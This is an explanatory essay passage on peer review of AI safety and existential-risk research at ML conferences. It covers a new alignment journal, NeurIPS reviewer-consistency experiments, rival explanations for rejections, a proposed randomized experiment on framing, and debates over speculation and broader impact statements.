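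The journal will begin with foundational research, such as the theory of agents, safety proofs and methods of oversight, along with experiments that inform this work. The organizers chose this area because researchers often told them that conferences serve it badly. Silva and Oduro found only 37 papers on agent foundations among 69,290, which fits that complaint, but the number could also be low because theorists rarely submitted papers.

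Reviewers will be paid and named. For each accepted paper, they will write a short guide explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. The organizers want reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding, and they doubt that anyone can reliably assess its long-term effects. Authors would therefore not have to persuade reviewers that a theorem makes extinction less likely.

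At the time of the announcement, the journal was still looking for editors and reviewers. It had money for its first year, and the organizers expected to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them, but warned that the first ones would take longer.

One reader thought the announcement addressed the LessWrong community more than the wider research world, and cited phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". The organizers said this was how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. Another reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, arguing that the main open questions about alignment are philosophical. The organizers replied that it would depend on finding a suitable editor, and that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical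 field.

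## Did the framing cause rejections, and is "too speculative" a fair objection?

ICML rejected the paper by Ngo and colleagues as "too speculative", and ICLR published a revised version the next year. Conferences often reach opposite decisions even about an unchanged paper. A reader who doesn't know how often that happens can tell little from these two decisions about whether the paper's subject caused the rejection.

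### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has measured this twice. In 2014 the program chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups and had each group judge those papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for 166 papers. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then divided them at random between two copies of the paper without telling them about the other copy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 882 of these papers.

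| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share with opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Chance that a second committee would reject an accepted paper | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Chance that a second committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

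If committees had chosen at random at the 2021 acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers got in only because of the committee they happened to get. In 24 cases in 2021, the members of each committee agreed among themselves, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

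Score = quality on which reviewers agree + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the chairs corrected for leniency, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Those opinions could include a reviewer's feelings about long-term AI risk, as well as tastes in mathematics, prose and experimental design.

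No one has run such an experiment at ICLR, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) simulated second committees from public scores and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers for 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. This is an exploratory estimate by one independent researcher, and it may be too low. When Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021 papers that had reached a decision, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the true figure was 26.6%.

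### What one rejection can prove

The 14.9% chance of a reversal is an average that includes hopeless papers. A borderline paper's chance is much higher. If *p* is the probability that any one committee accepts a paper, then:

Chance that two committees disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a paper has an even chance of acceptance in each of two independent reviews, the decisions will differ 50% of the time. The rejection comes first in half of those cases, so a quarter of such papers would be rejected and then accepted even if nobody revised them. With a 25% chance of acceptance (*p* = 0.25), about 19% still would be. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other high-quality venues.

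Even a strong prejudice would be hard to detect from one paper's history. Suppose existential-risk framing cuts a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to 25%, and a version with softened framing then has a 50% chance at the next conference. The paper would be rejected and then accepted 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.5), compared with 25% (0.5 × 0.5) if the framing made no difference. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing this history, put the probability of prejudice at only 60%.

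A written reason such as "too speculative" is some evidence that the framing caused a rejection. But a chair who narrowly decides against a paper has to give a reason, and will naturally pick the paper's most visible weakness. After the 2021 experiment, the organizers asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. Each of those papers would still have received one set of reviews explaining what was wrong with it.

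Authors' own explanations for rejection need similar caution, because most authors expect their papers to be accepted. In 2021, NeurIPS told authors that it had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years, then asked them to estimate their own chances. The median estimate was 70%, and the actual acceptance rate that year was 25.8%. Rejection therefore surprises many authors, and those whose research has an unusual motive can attribute the rejection to that motive.

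This evidence doesn't rule out prejudice among reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong if they judged papers by counting references. Similarly, if nearly all reviewers disliked talk of extinction, both committees would reject a paper that discussed it, and their decisions would count as agreement in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence also see some benefit in inconsistency, since it can keep reviewers from rejecting one type of paper every time.

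### Rival explanations

Several other explanations fit a rejection, or a later acceptance, as well as the framing does.

| Explanation | How it could change the decision | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak experiments | Authors can't test future systems, so they use grids and simple games | Reviewers make the same complaint about papers with ordinary motives |
| Unfamiliar style | The paper has forum vocabulary, long informal arguments or few comparisons with other methods | Scores go up when authors rewrite the paper and keep its motive |
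| Reviewer mismatch | Nobody on the committee knows the earlier work | Reviewers report low confidence or dwell on side issues |
| Changed text | The later version has new results or clearer definitions | Successive drafts differ in much more than the motive |
| Changed times | The subject has become fashionable, or events have made a forecast more believable | Related papers without the framing also become easier to publish |

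Most of these could apply to the paper by Ngo and colleagues.

A paper's chance of acceptance may depend on how fashionable its subject is. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* compares ten fast-growing subjects at ICLR with ten established subjects that were shrinking or growing slowly. In 2025 the average acceptance rate was 40.5% for the fast-growing subjects and 27.5% for the established ones. In 2026 the rates were 32.5% and 24.6%. New subjects may attract stronger researchers, so the gap doesn't necessarily show favoritism. But it does mean that the year an author submits a safety paper could matter as much as the wording of its introduction.

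Style can also affect a score when the content stays the same, at least if the reviewer is a language model. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, producing a confident and a cautious version of each. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words and the confident ones 0.8, while the scientific content mostly survived, according to automated checks. Several language models then reviewed the papers and consistently preferred the confident versions. Authors who write honestly about the distant future have to hedge a lot, so such a reviewer might mark them down.

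*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that language models also tend to undervalue research on bias, fairness, limitations and other negative topics. Extinction is a negative topic too, but when other language models had written the papers, scores rose with the number of negative keywords. Neither study shows how human reviewers behave.

### How to test the framing

No published experiment or matched comparison appears to isolate the effect of existential-risk framing. Researchers could start by comparing existing papers, as *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) did to study the effect of reviews written with AI assistance. That study paired ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one of the two had received an AI-assisted review. The assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 4.9 points for borderline papers.

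A similar study could pair papers that mention existential risk with papers that don't, but matching them by review score would hide part of the effect. If reviewers dislike the framing, they will probably give lower scores, so a comparison of papers with equal scores would measure only what area chairs do after the reviews are in. Matching only by topic and method avoids this problem, but the paired papers might differ in quality.

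An experiment with randomized introductions would solve both problems:

1. The researchers choose technical papers whose methods and results make sense without the motive, such as the invented reward-learning paper, and get the authors' permission.
2. They write three introductions for each paper, equally long and equally confident. One is about reliable household robots, another about a powerful system that drives humanity extinct, and another about a future system that cures most diseases.
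3. Each reviewer receives one version at random, without knowing the purpose of the study.
4. Reviewers rate soundness and significance separately and recommend acceptance or rejection.

If the paper does as badly with the introduction about curing diseases as with the one about extinction, reviewers object to speculation in general, but if it does badly only with the one about extinction, they object to that subject. Soundness ratings should be the same for all three versions, since the experiments are identical.

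Liu and Jecmen (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, showed that researchers can run such a trial. They recruited 108 researchers to review a paper constructed for the experiment, and hid the real question, which was whether reviewers cling to their original scores. But with only 108 reviewers divided between two versions of a paper, a trial here would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a drop in recommendations to accept from 50% to 25%. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would require about 385 reviewers for each version (with an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% threshold for false alarms).

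A conference could run a larger test by sending two copies of each paper, with different introductions, to separate committees. When NeurIPS sent identical copies of 882 papers to two sets of committees in 2021, one set accepted 206 and the other 195, so chance alone produced a gap of 11. With that many papers, a gap of about 30 would suggest that the introduction had a real effect. Few authors could honestly use both introductions, though, so a real trial would be much smaller and would depend on volunteers. NeurIPS already experiments on live reviewing, and in 2026 it is randomly assigning participating reviewers to work with or without a language model on each paper.

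The design does not suit papers whose main claim is about the risk itself, because a new introduction would leave the disputed argument in place. For those papers, researchers could compare an essay predicting catastrophe with one predicting a great benefit on equally weak evidence.

### Arguments about speculation

Whether speculation gets papers rejected is a separate question from whether it should. Reviewers can check a proof, rerun code or look for a missing comparison, but they can't check a forecast about a system that nobody has built. If they accept one alarming forecast because it seems plausible, they have little reason to refuse the next. A skeptical reviewer need not believe that AI is safe, and may simply think that long chains of abstract reasoning are unreliable when no observations constrain them.

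Safety researchers reply that their work has to come before the failure it is meant to prevent. If losing control of AI would be permanent, nobody could collect the missing evidence afterward and try again. This is a strong reason for a conference to allow research on unobserved dangers. It doesn't help reviewers decide which papers to accept, because an author with a far-fetched scenario can make the same argument. Researchers still have to offer something others can test now, such as a smaller version of the failure or a prediction about the next generation of models.

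Another complaint is that a dramatic motive makes a modest result look important. A method that prevents a few broken vases in a simulation may seem more significant after a paragraph about human survival. Acceptance by the conference may then make that paragraph's claims seem more credible, although the reviewers checked only the simulation. The dispute over the title of Turner's power-seeking paper shows that this worry has some basis.

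Researchers can rightly answer that an author's fear of extinction has no bearing on whether a theorem is valid, but reviewers also have to judge its significance. If the theorem is of interest only in connection with a future catastrophe, a reviewer can't assess its importance without forming some view of the catastrophe. If it is also relevant to household robots or ordinary reinforcement learning, the reviewer can accept it on those grounds and ignore the rest.

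Papers with hopeful motives deserve the same scrutiny, and there are signs that they don't always get it. In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss the possible negative effects of their research. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, examined 231 of the resulting statements from accepted papers. It found that 84 (36%) discussed positive effects, some of them exclusively, despite the request for negative ones. One statement expressed the belief that such advances "will do more good than harm", a forecast about society that no machine learning experiment could establish. Other people's untested optimism doesn't make a prediction of extinction any better supported, but a reviewer who calls only one of the two too speculative must have some other objection.

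Critics also argue that attention to a future catastrophe can draw money and effort away from people whom AI is harming now. Surveys of AI researchers raise a similar question about priorities. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which runs such surveys, defends asking about existential risk. She thinks at least one survey should do so, though not necessarily to the exclusion of everything else, and that different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful. Some researchers also worried that the group's funding from effective altruists may have influenced how it framed the questions.

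Concerns may add to one another, as Grace says, but grants, reviewers' time and places on a program are limited. Funders and conference organizers control these resources and can weigh one subject against another, while a reviewer with a single paper is poorly placed to do so. If a reviewer rejected a good reward-learning method because of one sentence about extinction, any other paper might take its place on the program, not necessarily one on biased hiring.

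### Motive and thesis

"Too speculative" is a different objection when the speculation is a paper's thesis than when it is only its motivation. In the invented reward-learning paper, the authors could delete the sentence about humanity and keep all their evidence. A reviewer who finds that sentence unconvincing can ask them to qualify or remove it. Rejecting the paper over it would be disproportionate, unless the authors rely on the catastrophe to make an otherwise trivial result seem significant.

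When authors claim that ordinary training will probably produce systems that seize power, reviewers can fairly ask for support, and a weak argument is a good reason for rejection. But the objection is much more useful if the reviewer names the step that lacks support, as the essayist who criticized Ngo and colleagues did by pointing to their claim about broad goals. Authors can then respond with evidence, a narrower claim or a counterargument. If reviewers say only that the whole subject is speculative, authors can do little except change topics or try another conference.

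Authors can sometimes avoid the disputed forecast by arguing conditionally. An economist wrote on a forum that journals had rejected his paper on extinction risk and economic growth seven times without sending it to reviewers. When a journal did send it out, one reviewer complained that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. The economist replied that his main argument didn't depend on any particular probability, because in most of the cases he modeled, even a very small chance of extinction justified more spending on prevention. A reviewer can check whether that conclusion follows from the model without knowing how likely extinction is. Reviewers can still criticize the model's assumptions, as they can in any economic theory paper.

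The right standard also depends on the track. NeurIPS said in 2025 that it has separate committees and criteria for its main program, its datasets and benchmarks track, and its position paper track. A main-track reviewer can therefore reasonably tell authors that their essay belongs in the position track. ICML did not yet offer that option to Ngo and colleagues.

### What the conferences ask authors to imagine

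A general rule against speculation would be hard to reconcile with NeurIPS's own instructions to authors. In 2020 it required all of its more than 9,000 submissions, including purely theoretical ones, to have a broader impact statement describing the good and bad consequences the research might have for society. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics experts, but the organizers could not reject it on ethical grounds alone.

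In 2021 NeurIPS made the statement optional, narrowed it to negative effects, added a checklist and ethical guidelines, and allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The review form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reproduce, required every reviewer to say whether the authors had adequately addressed potential negative effects on society. Other conferences followed. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a leading computer vision conference adapted the guidelines that year and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work concretely.

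Under these rules, authors aren't entitled to acceptance just because they fear a catastrophe. In an impact statement, authors warn readers about their own work, and the warning earns them no credit for novelty or significance. When they use a possible harm in the introduction to explain why the work is worth publishing, reviewers can reasonably ask for more support. But reviewers can't say that unobserved harms have no place in machine learning papers when the organizers have told authors to think about them.

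Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers, which suggest how reviewers handled such harms in practice. Most (67) raised issues such as discrimination, privacy, surveillance or questionable datasets, and 21 were about missing documentation or other breaches of policy. The ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing something in only six. One explained that the authors did "not have to 'fix'" the problems but should be able to discuss them. The sample leans toward lenient cases, because NeurIPS kept the ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers private. Still, reviewers usually responded to an uncertain harm by asking for more discussion, and they could respond to a doubtful sentence about extinction in the same way.

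Reviewers also disagreed about which papers needed an ethics review. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers. By comparison, each set of committees accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. Opinions about possible harm therefore seem to depend even more on the individual reviewer than opinions about quality do, though 45 flags is a small sample.

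The review form listed seven ethical areas, including discrimination, privacy and legal compliance, but not loss of control over AI. A reviewer worried about loss of control could have chosen "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", for which the form gave human rights as its example.

Researchers do not seem to have measured how often authors mentioned catastrophic risk in their statements. Liu and colleagues sorted the 2021 statements mainly by whether authors took responsibility for possible harms. They found 33 that described malicious users, 18 that said theoretical work had no effect on society and 26 that proposed a way to reduce the harm. Their examples include a warning that a method could help someone develop biochemical weapons and a proposal to use human preferences to keep agents aligned with people's values. Neither example shows whether its author was worried about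 extinction.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied how specific and how certain authors were about consequences in their statements for the 2020 conference. It highlights bias, the environment, labor and privacy. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) also studied that year's statements, using a program to extract them from the papers. It cites a guide to writing the statement whose authors include Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe, so people who work on long-term risk helped advise others on what to write.

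With such a program, someone could search the 2020 statements for terms such as "extinction" and "loss of human control", then read the matches. That year is especially promising because every author had to write about consequences, including those who had left a long-term concern out of the introduction. The search would cover only accepted papers, and authors could still choose not to mention the concern, so the resulting count would be a minimum.
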